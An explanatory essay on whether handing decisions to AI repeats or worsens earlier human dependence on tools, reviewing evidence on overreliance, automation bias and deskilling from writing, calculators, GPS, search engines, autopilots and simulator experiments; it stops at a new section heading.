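# Does delegating decisions to AI repeat or worsen human dependence on technology?

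## What does it mean to depend on a technology?

A person, firm or society depends on a technology if losing it would leave them substantially worse off. People depend on writing to keep records, on calculators for arithmetic, on satellite navigation to find their way and on autopilots to fly long routes. When most of these tools arrived, someone warned that people would lose an ability. Since the early 2020s people have also been handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether this repeats the old pattern, strengthens it or does something new.

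A driver in an unfamiliar city follows a satellite navigator to a hotel. A graduate with two job offers describes both to an AI assistant, asks which to take, and accepts the one it picks. Both let a machine settle something, but the cases differ in three of the properties that Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use to sort tasks in *Intelligent AI Delegation*: verifiability (how hard it is to check the result), reversibility (how far one can undo the effects) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference rather than fact). The driver knows within the hour whether the directions worked, can turn round after a wrong turning, and asked a question with a clear right answer. The graduate will never find out what the other job would have been like, can resign but not without some loss, and asked a question whose answer depends partly on what the graduate wants from life. The driver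 had also already chosen the destination and needed only a route, whereas the graduate let the assistant come closer to choosing the goal itself.

### The terms

*Delegation* means handing a task or decision to a person or system and acting on the result. A traveller delegates by asking a travel agent to book a flight and then boarding it. Writers on AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps with little supervision, emphasise authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf, and Tomašev and colleagues add that someone must also accept responsibility for the outcome. By that stricter standard, the driver hardly delegates at all, because the driver still controls the car.

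*Reliance* is a wider term that covers any use of a tool's output in one's own work or choices, wise or unwise. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast is relying on the forecast. Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems to save time or lighten their workload, which has little to do with how much they trust them.

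*Overreliance* is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgment would have been better. For example, a phone keyboard changes "definitely" to "defiantly" and the writer sends the message anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a more serious case, in which lawyers filed a court brief containing six precedents that a language model had made up.

Researchers can count cases of overreliance when a question has a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the traditional approach, which treats following wrong advice as overreliance and ignoring right advice as underreliance. But a person who accepts correct advice may have already thought the same thing, so this agreement doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. A newer approach therefore measures how often people reject wrong advice and get the answer right by themselves, and how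 often they switch from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the advice.

Neither count works for the graduate, because nobody knows which choice is right. Ibrahim and colleagues think this makes overreliance harder to detect in life choices, and that it is possibly more consequential there. Researchers studying AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional company, have the same difficulty, since no one can say how much comfort from a chatbot is too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) proposes looking at the pattern of use instead of setting a threshold of intensity, for example by asking whether use has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. By that standard, consulting AI once about a job would not make the graduate overreliant, but being unable to settle on a flat, a holiday or a reply to a friend without asking might.

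*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it, even against other evidence. Overreliance is the error this tendency often produces. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) makes the usual distinction between errors of commission, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgment, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no alert appeared. A driver commits an error of commission by following a navigator's instruction to turn into a street despite a sign marking it closed. Running out of fuel because the warning light failed, even though the trip meter showed an unusually long distance since the last fill, is an error of omission.

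*Cognitive offloading* means using something outside the head to reduce the mental effort a task needs. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) collects everyday examples from earlier research, such as counting on one's fingers, writing a note, setting a reminder, and tilting one's head to read a sideways page. Offloading need not involve delegating any decision. Someone who writes a shopping list doesn't have to remember the items but still decides what to buy.

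*Deskilling* is losing an ability because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice, as when a driver who once parallel-parked with ease lets the car do it for five years and can no longer manage a tight space. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while the accumulation wears the skill away. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire an ability because a tool did the work through which people learn it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on, so that the learner's first real attempt at driving comes when it switches off. Greengrass describes a related problem, *mis-skilling*, in which a person absorbs a tool's errors into their own later reasoning.

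There is probably a limit to what people can lose in these ways. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish skills learned through practice, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from the basic cognitive abilities that underlie all skills, such as working memory and selective attention. Training barely changes the basic abilities, and the psychologists suspect that offloading may barely change them either, though they leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

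Dependence on a tool concerns what would happen without it, however well or badly someone uses it. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, distinguishes dependence from both addiction and overreliance. Dependence can be a sensible adaptation to something useful, whereas addiction involves a breakdown of control. Dependence and overreliance can also occur separately. An accountant who checks every figure may depend heavily on a spreadsheet without ever overrelying on it, and a shopper who buys a bad mattress because an app recommended it has overrelied on the app once without depending on it.

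### Measuring dependence by taking the tool away

The definition suggests its own test, which is to remove the tool and see how far performance falls. Suppose, to invent an example, that a worker who assesses insurance claims scores 70 out of 100 on a standard set of cases. With an AI tool the score rises to 90. A year later the employer switches the tool off for a day and the worker, tested on similar cases, scores 60. The tool brought a gain of 20 points and its removal costs 30. The extra 10 are skill that the worker had at the start and no longer has. If $U_0$ is the unaided score at the start, $A$ the score with the tool and $U_1$ the unaided score afterwards, then

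$$A - U_1 = (A - U_0) + (U_0 - U_1),$$

or 30 = 20 + 10. The drop is the help the tool gave plus the skill the person lost.

Because the drop has these two parts, its size is a poor measure of lost skill. The table adds three more invented workers who use the same tool for the same year.

| Invented worker | Alone at the start | With the tool | Alone a year later | Drop on removal | Change in own skill |
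|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claims assessor | 70 | 90 | 60 | 30 | −10 |
| A colleague who keeps in practice | 70 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| A colleague with little aptitude for the work | 30 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| An apprentice | 20 | 90 | 25 | 65 | +5 |

The colleague with little aptitude suffers twice the assessor's drop but has lost no ability, because this worker would always have scored 30 alone. Similarly, people see badly when they take off their glasses, even though wearing them did not damage their eyes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that performing worse after a useful resource is removed is not in itself evidence that using it did any damage.

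Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues conclude that the right comparison is with the path the person would otherwise have followed, not with a fixed starting point. The apprentice's score rose slightly, but if apprentices who trained without the tool reach 60 in the same year, this one is 35 points short of where ordinary practice would have led. This is never-skilling, and a before-and-after comparison cannot detect it. The assessor's score fell by 10 points. If assessors who never had the tool also fell, from 70 to 65, because the cases got harder, the tool caused only 5 points of that loss. If they improved to 75, the tool left the assessor 15 points behind.

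*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that studies in this area commonly compare people's performance before they have AI, while they work with it, and after it is removed. A comparison group that never has the tool shows how people would have performed without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), for example, one group solved twelve fraction problems with an AI assistant and then faced further problems without it. They did better than the control group while they had help and worse once it was gone, and they also skipped more problems. Their lower scores may therefore partly reflect giving up sooner rather than forgetting mathematics. The researchers also acknowledge a flaw in their screening. They excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass that check with the assistant's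 answers, which may have made the gap look larger than it was.

A test on the day the technology is removed can't show whether a loss of skill will last. If the claims assessor's score climbs back to 70 after two weeks of practice, the 10-point loss was temporary, but if it is still 60 after a year, the loss is more lasting. The method also needs answers that can be scored, so it works well for insurance claims and fractions but badly for the graduate's choice of job.

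### When dependence becomes a risk

Most people depend on electricity, and a household that loses power for a week loses its heating, its lights and the contents of its freezer. The drop is very large by the withdrawal measure, but hardly anyone concludes that the household was wrong to connect to the grid. The claims assessor is in a similar position. If the tool is unavailable for a share $f$ of working days, the assessor's average score is $90 - 30f$, including the effect of lost skill. This is lower than the original 70 only if the tool is missing on more than two days out of three.

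Depending on a technology is risky, first of all, when it can fail at a critical moment, even if it is reliable on average. Hospitals keep generators because a power cut during surgery can do harm that a year of reliable power doesn't make up for. One failure can also affect many users at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a fault in one AI model can spread to every application built on it, across healthcare, finance and education.

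A tool can also make mistakes that are harder to notice than a power cut, such as inventing a legal precedent that looks real. Ibrahim and colleagues use this point to explain why few people worry about what calculators do to mental arithmetic. Calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models, they argue, were not yet reliable enough to provide the same protection, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgment, the abilities they would need to catch the errors.

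A supplier can also raise the price of a technology, change it or close the service. This gives the supplier more leverage over users who would do much worse without it.

The last danger is losing an ability that matters for its own sake, and it would remain even if the tool were perfect, always available and free. Most people would not mind if a city-dweller forgot how to light a fire, but losing the ability to weigh up one's own life is more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that rests on competence, meaning the understanding, planning and self-regulation a person needs to form judgments and act on them. A graduate who could no longer think through a choice of career would have lost some of that competence even if the assistant picked better jobs.

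### Three views of AI

The *replication view* is the claim that dependence on AI repeats earlier dependence on technology, with the same causes and effects of similar size. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) give the historical argument for it in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and printing, the telephone and the internet each raised similar fears. Kallel and El Louadi argue that people and institutions adapted each time, and that a long run of failed predictions should make us less confident in the next one. They do not think this settles the matter, since AI may differ in kind from earlier technologies.

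The view that AI repeats earlier dependence on technology would gain support if tests without the tool showed that people lost about as much skill from using AI as from using older tools to the same extent. The historical record shows less harm from calculators than from satellite navigation. The view would be stronger if the losses were limited to the task people handed over, if practice restored the skill, and if people put the effort they saved into other demanding work. A clearly larger loss from the same amount of use would count against it, as would a loss that schools and employers had tried and failed to repair with the methods they had used for earlier tools.

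According to the *amplification view*, the causes of dependence are old, chiefly disuse and automation bias, but the effects of AI are larger, faster or broader. Speed is the easiest part to document. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share using personal computers three years after those came out. But the survey measured use, and a person can use a tool every day without being much worse off after losing it. The claim about breadth is more serious. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that AI could cause broad deskilling across connected abilities, whereas the calculator affected only one.

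The view would gain support if the same people lost ground in several unrelated tasks at once, or lost more skill per month of use than users of older tools. It would lose support if, as Cash and colleagues expect, the harm were limited to the particular skills people offload, or if the apparent extra harm disappeared when researchers compared heavy users with people who had started at the same level.

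The *difference-in-kind view* holds that AI brings a form of dependence that earlier tools could not produce. A larger result in a withdrawal test would not support this view, because its defenders base it on what people hand over. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that earlier tools supported separate mental functions, whereas generative AI increasingly explains, weighs evidence and recommends, until taking back independent judgment may become prohibitively difficult. Margondai and colleagues write that older tools, unlike AI, took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. They regard the argument as a hypothesis with early and limited evidence.

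Supporting this view would require evidence of an effect that calculators and navigation systems don't produce, however much people use them. For example, a person might lose both a skill and the ability to notice when the tool is wrong, and so be unable to see their dependence. Or a graduate's wishes might drift towards whatever the assistant tends to recommend, so that its choices look better and better by a standard it helped to set. Finding the same effects among users of older automation would count against the view. Finding them among people who have long left their decisions to a parent, a broker or a priest would complicate it, because dependence on people differs from dependence on things. The effects might then be new for a tool but already familiar from relationships with people. Experiments can't settle some of the disagreement. A person can believe that letting a machine choose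 their career is a loss even when it chooses well, and a withdrawal test can't show whether they are right.

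## What happened to people who came to depend on earlier tools?

People worried about writing and then about calculators, and the claim that nothing much happened is about half true. The evidence is far better for some tools than for others. Researchers have compared pupils with and without calculators in more than 120 studies, according to Brookings (2016), an American research institute, but nobody ever did the equivalent for writing.

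### Writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in about 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth invents writing and brings it to King Thamus of Egypt, promising that it will make Egyptians wiser and improve their memory. Thamus replies that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He predicts that people who learn to write will stop exercising their memories because they will trust written marks instead. He says writing helps with reminding, which is different from remembering. He also expects readers to take in a great deal without a teacher and to think themselves wise when they are not.

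Socrates also complains that a written text is like a painting, which looks alive but can't answer questions. A text reaches both people who understand it and people who don't, and it can't correct those who misread it. This complaint doesn't fit chatbots well, since they answer questions, but the worry about people who mistake access to information for knowledge still applies fairly well.

Thamus was probably right about memory, at least in a narrow sense. Professional reciters in Plato's Greece performed long stretches of Homer by heart, which hardly any modern reader of Homer could do. But nobody tested the memories of Greeks before and after they learned to read, and literacy arrived with so many other changes that we can't isolate its effect now. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, writes that Socrates's fears seem misplaced, particularly since writing things down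 helps people remember them. The research behind that remark appears to compare handwriting with typing, not with learning something by heart.

Frankel also describes an experiment that comes closer to what Thamus said about trusting outside marks. In 2019, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave volunteers a list of words to memorise and let them type the words out as an aid. The researchers then secretly added a word to the typed list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

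Few people would give up writing to regain the trained memory it replaced. Margondai and colleagues observe that most scholars do not believe literacy diminished human thought. That judgment weighs the loss of trained memory against the gain of libraries, so Thamus could still have been right that writing would weaken memory.

### Calculators

In 1974 a calculator that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide cost nearly $50, according to Ellington (2000) in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*. The main American association of mathematics teachers encouraged schools to use them anyway, but many teachers disagreed. In a magazine survey from the mid-1970s, cited by Kelly and Burkell (2025) in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, who are about twelve. The common fear was that calculators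 would become a crutch. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times article *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* described parents and teachers who still thought children would become so dependent on calculators that they would never really learn to add or divide.

Most of what researchers know comes from meta-analyses, which convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils often improved them. In the fourth grade, however, at age nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils. Margondai and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that calculators improved skills but do not mention the fourth-grade result.

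Ellington's dissertation updated the work with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000, and the 2003 journal version covered 54. When pupils could use calculators in the test, they did better in all grades and at all levels of ability, as expected. The tests without calculators are more informative. Low-ability pupils in all grades, and average pupils in high school, had better pencil-and-paper skills if they had used calculators in class. Average pupils up to the eighth grade and high-ability pupils of any age were neither better nor worse at routine operations. Problem solving improved in all grades.

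This is a good result for calculators, but the evidence is weakest on young children and long-term retention. Brookings points out that fewer than 20% of the studies in the 2003 analysis covered fourth grade and below, the years when children learn arithmetic and when Hembree and Dessart had found harm. Very few studies retested pupils later, so Ellington could draw no firm conclusion about whether the skills lasted.

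Earlier reviewers disagreed about whether calculators help weaker pupils. Ellington describes a 1982 review by Neubauer, who thought they did not and advised schools to keep calculators out of the elementary grades. In 1993 Gilchrist concluded that calculators did help these pupils, by letting them get past their poor computation and work on solving problems. A Vanderbilt University study, reported in *The Calculator Question* (Cavanagh, 2008), may explain some of the disagreement. It found that a calculator either helped elementary pupils or made no difference, depending on how well they already knew their multiplication facts.

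In these studies, both groups followed the same mathematics curriculum, and one of them also had calculators. The evidence therefore supports the claim that children who are learning arithmetic in the usual way don't lose it by also using a calculator, but not any claim about a school that stops teaching long division because a machine can do it. Kelly and Burkell find no good evidence that reliance on calculators has made people worse at arithmetic. They think the exchange would be reasonable even if it had, since arithmetic is a simple skill and pupils get more time for harder mathematics.

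### Satellite navigation

People have two worries about navigation devices that are easy to confuse. One is that a person who follows instructions learns less about the route. The other is that years of following instructions weaken the ability to find one's way without them.

There is reasonable evidence that people learn routes less well when they rely on GPS. In a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, people walked six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or from memory after an experimenter had guided them once. The GPS group was worse than the guided group at pointing back to the start and at drawing the route.

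The best-known evidence for the longer-term worry comes from Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They recruited 60 people aged 19 to 35 who drove regularly in Montreal, and analysed 50 of them. One test used a virtual maze with twelve paths leading out from a central platform, surrounded by mountains, trees and pyramids. Participants faced two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one had an object at the end. They could learn where the path lay relative to the landscape ("a bit to the right of the pyramids") or learn a rule ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). The researchers then paired each path with a different neighbour. Participants who had learned the layout could still choose correctly, but those who had learned the rule tended to choose the wrong path.

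People who had spent more hours using GPS over their lives did slightly worse on the first round of this test. The correlation was −0.22, so GPS use accounted for about 5% of the differences in people's scores. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with eleven measures of navigation for the whole group, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant.

They also retested 13 of the 50 people about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second round of the maze test, with a correlation of −0.68. Later papers cite this steeper decline, which is based on these 13 people. The confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the relationship could be anywhere from very strong to weak. On the first round of the same test, there was no relationship.

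Correlations like these can arise because GPS weakens navigation, because weak navigators use GPS more, or because something else affects both. Dahmani and Bohbot think the first explanation is the likely one, since heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower than light users did. But these ratings are weak evidence of ability. They had no relationship to performance in the study's second maze, and in the first maze, people with higher ratings learned faster but then did worse on the test. If people judge their own ability poorly, weak navigators could be using GPS more without knowing that they are weak. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions and ask for a larger replication.

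In *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and pooled results from 18 of them. People who used GPS more tended to have slightly poorer knowledge of their environment (−0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). The pooled link between GPS use and the ability to find one's way was close to zero and very uncertain. The reviewers judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate to high risk of bias.

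All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users had less environmental knowledge. Six studies gave people a GPS device and tested what they learned. Two found better learning, two found worse and two found no difference. One would expect this difference between the two kinds of study if weak navigators simply use GPS more, but it could also appear if the damage takes years and a single experiment is too short to detect it.

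Age may also matter. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025), healthy older people who used GPS more felt less sure of their sense of direction but did no worse on objective navigation tests, possibly because they had learned to find their way long before GPS was common. Kelly and Burkell worry more about new drivers. Children usually learn arithmetic before a teacher lets them use a calculator, but nobody makes young drivers learn to navigate before they use GPS, so the likelier harm is never-skilling, or failing to learn the skill at all.

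Because of satellite navigation, people probably know less about the places they pass through, and they may have lost a little of their ability to find their way. In exchange, they reach their destinations faster and with fewer mistakes, and most drivers evidently think this is worthwhile.

### Search engines

People feared that search engines would make them stop remembering anything they could look up. *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, reported four experiments on this question. In one, participants typed forty trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more than those who believed it would save them. In another, the computer filed each statement in a folder with a generic name such as FACTS or DATA, and participants recalled the folder better than the statement. In a third,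 people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour in which words such as "Google" appeared, possibly because they were already thinking about computers.

Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one of Sparrow's, which failed to replicate. Margondai and colleagues note that parts of Sparrow's study have repeatedly failed to replicate, and they decline to use it as evidence. But Camerer and colleagues repeated the colour-naming experiment, which has the least to do with whether people forget what they can look up. Schooler and Storm (2021) tested the saved-or-erased comparison and reported that people do remember saved information less well if they regard the saving as reliable. Cameras seem to have a similar effect. Frankel describes a 2018 study in which people who photographed objects in a museum remembered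 less of what was on display.

Suppose the original results were all correct. They would still be weak evidence of lost ability. The people who thought the computer would erase their notes remembered more, so their memories worked when they expected to need them. What changed was how much effort they spent on a particular list of facts during one session in a laboratory. Nobody in these experiments was tested after years of searching, and the saving effect might disappear as soon as people stopped expecting help. (Experimenters have since compared search engines with AI directly, on harder tasks than trivia.)

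### Autopilots

The warnings about automation in aviation had the most detailed theory behind them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set it out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they regard human operators as unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

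People are bad at both monitoring automated systems and taking over when they fail. Research on vigilance had found that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and because something has already gone wrong, the operator has to be better than usual at a job they no longer do. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge also warned that early success would mislead people, because the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and the next generation would not have those skills. She added that the most successful automated systems, which almost never need a person, may need the most investment in training people.

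Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen working airline pilots into a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours in the air. All of them had learned to fly on basic instruments, with no autopilot and no flight director, the display that shows which control movements to make. Only two still sometimes practised flying this way.

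The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had kept most of their manual flying skill. While arriving and approaching to land, they did not do significantly worse flying manually than using the automation. Their lapses came with partial automation. After abandoning a landing and climbing away, pilots who followed the flight director by hand strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 with no flight director. Casner and colleagues call the pilots rusty and recommend some extra practice.

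The results for navigation were different. An airliner's flight computer normally stores the route, tracks the aircraft along it and shows the position on a map. The researchers took the computer away and asked the sixteen pilots to navigate by radio beacons, a method they had all learned in training but none had practised recently.

| Navigation task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a serious error (of 16) |
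|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final course for landing | 4 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The first two rows suggest that the pilots remembered how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

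The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns crews about faulty instruments and then introduced three faults. The pilots almost always noticed the faults and said so, but they were worse at acting on them. When one altimeter gave false readings, only 69% checked it against the others in the cockpit, and 75% drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off four times or more. Pilots who had practised handling odd instrument readings in refresher training did no better.

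In the simulator, then, the pilots could mostly still handle the controls, which is nearly the reverse of the familiar picture. But the results don't measure how much skill they had lost, because Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation and no scores from when these pilots were newly trained. False airspeed readings might also confuse a pilot who had never used an autopilot. Better evidence that skills fade comes from a 1971 experiment they build on, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' skill with the instruments and controls survived well, but their grasp of procedures, mental calculation and abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

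The pilots in the simulator were also supposed to be checking the flight computer's work, which ought to have kept them in practice. Every couple of minutes an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. The more often pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight, the more navigation errors they made, and the drifting accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight. But this is a correlation among sixteen people, and it could also be that less able pilots drift more.

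American rules already reflect the difference between the two kinds of skill. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after only six months. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. That advice is sensible but incomplete, because a pilot who turns off the autopilot and leaves the flight computer running mostly practices the skills that had held up best in the simulator. Casner and colleagues also recommended practice in navigating and diagnosing faults, possibly on desktop simulators.

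They added that hand-flying skills survive disuse if the pilot mastered them first, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. An airline that cut back basic training could not count on its pilots keeping those skills.

### Did the earlier fears prove empty?

Kallel and El Louadi's argument, that a long run of failed predictions should make people less confident in the next one, is fair as a rule about evidence. How much it supports depends on how one scores the run. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from past cases, makes this easy to see. If $k$ out of $n$ earlier fears came true, the rule puts the chance that the next one will at

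$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Counting all five fears as false alarms gives an estimate of 1 in 7, or about 14%, while counting the fourth graders' arithmetic and the pilots' navigation as real losses gives 3 in 7, or about 43%. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the formula assumes that the cases are alike, and the dispute is about whether AI is like a calculator. Even so, counting two debatable cases as losses triples the estimate.

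People say "it turned out fine" about two different outcomes. Sometimes the predicted loss did not happen, as with most pupils who used calculators. In other cases people did lose an ability and decided they did not mind, which is roughly what happened with trained memory and knowledge of local streets. The prediction was wrong only in the first case. The second gives some comfort about AI only if people would be similarly content to lose the ability at stake.

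Some of the feared harms may also have been limited because people acted on the warnings. Schools kept teaching arithmetic. Regulators limited how long a pilot could go without flying, partly because of early research on forgetting. If a harm doesn't appear after people take a precaution, that is a poor reason to skip the precaution next time. It's hard to say how much the warnings helped, since many schools would have kept teaching arithmetic anyway.

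The list may understate harm because it consists of tools that people kept, and the people judging the results mostly grew up with them. A driver who has never found the way unaided has nothing to compare the experience with. The usual list-makers may also overlook harm to some groups. Dahmani and Bohbot cite work by Aporta and Higgs on the Inuit, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and stars. A GPS device picks the most direct route without regard to safety, and relying heavily on one in the far north can be life-threatening if it breaks. A fair list would include that. It is still difficult to name a thinking tool that plainly did lasting damage to a whole society. There may be none, or people may stop noticing the damage after a generation, and the evidence on these five tools can't show which. The list may also overstate harm in some ways, since people have surely forgotten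 plenty of false alarms.

The sceptic has a stronger argument, which is that the losses were narrow. Many of the warnings were about the mind in general, but none of the five cases shows a general decline. Where people lost something, it was close to the task they had handed over, as Cash and colleagues would expect. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. People whose minds are failing may give up on technology, which would produce the same association, but it is not what one would predict if everyday technology caused general mental decline. History therefore gives good grounds for doubting that AI will cause such a decline, but much weaker grounds for doubting that people will lose the particular abilities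 they stop using.

### Why some of the losses were mild

Calculators did the least damage and take over the smallest part of the work. Kelly and Burkell use Heersmink's (2024) distinction between tools that do a minor, routine part of a task and tools that do most or all of it. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and why. A driver with a navigator has handed over nearly all of the navigation, and a pilot with a flight computer has handed over the job of knowing where the aircraft is, except for checking the computer. The skills that suffered in the simulator were the ones the computer had taken over completely.

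Calculators are also reliable, which Ibrahim and colleagues say is why people don't worry about losing mental arithmetic. But Casner and colleagues point to growing evidence that people struggle to pay attention to an automated system that seldom fails, and Schooler and Storm's participants let go of information only when they trusted the computer to keep it. A very reliable tool may therefore cause more loss of skill while making that loss matter less. The worst combination is a tool that is usually right but occasionally wrong in ways that are hard to notice, such as an airspeed reading that looks normal while the aircraft slows towards a stall.

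Practice seems to have made the most difference, and people usually kept it up because somebody required it. Schools make children do sums by hand both before and after they start using calculators, and airlines must keep their pilots in practice at flying. But nobody checks whether experienced drivers can still read a map. All sixteen pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none had kept practising once the computer did it for them.

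## Do people defer to AI as they deferred to machines and experts before it?

The airline pilots who followed false airspeed readings in the experiment by Casner and colleagues had no correct airspeed to compare them with. In an earlier experiment, students using a much simpler simulator often followed the machine even though they had correct readings in front of them.

### Following a machine that is wrong

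*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid would sometimes be wrong and that the gauges and map never would be.

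The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have exposed the mistakes. Only one of them obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

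Over all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided ones. Skitka and colleagues wrote in 1999 that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the events at which the aid failed.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
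| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains when one subtracts the other two figures from the unaided group's total.)

Each time the aid was right it added about 0.13 correct responses per student, and each failure cost about 0.52. If the aid fails at a share $p$ of events, it does more good than harm as long as

$$0.13\,(1-p) > 0.52\,p,$$

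which means failing at fewer than one event in five. This aid failed at 12 in 100. The calculation assumes that people would follow a worse aid just as readily, and one might expect them to become more careful. But these students already thought the aid was worse than it was. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they followed it anyway.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research together with work on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. They traced both problems to limited attention. Complacency appears when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. The joystick in Skitka's simulator needed constant attention, so a gauge that the machine was already monitoring was an obvious place to save some. This account fits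 less well with the finding that the aided students tracked the target no better than the others. Whatever attention they saved did not go into the joystick.

If attention is the problem, telling people to be careful should do little, because a warning doesn't give them more attention. Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students flying alone or in pairs, bears this out in part. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions, told another that they must, and taught a third about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. None of this reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent, and neither did a second crew member. The lesson about errors significantly reduced obedience to wrong instructions, but the order to verify and the on-screen prompt did not. Students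 who received the lesson obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary briefing. That is a useful improvement, but they still obeyed more than four in ten wrong instructions straight after the lesson.

Experience did not prevent this bias either. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation in which professional pilots in two-person crews showed it, and Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices.

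### People also reject machines

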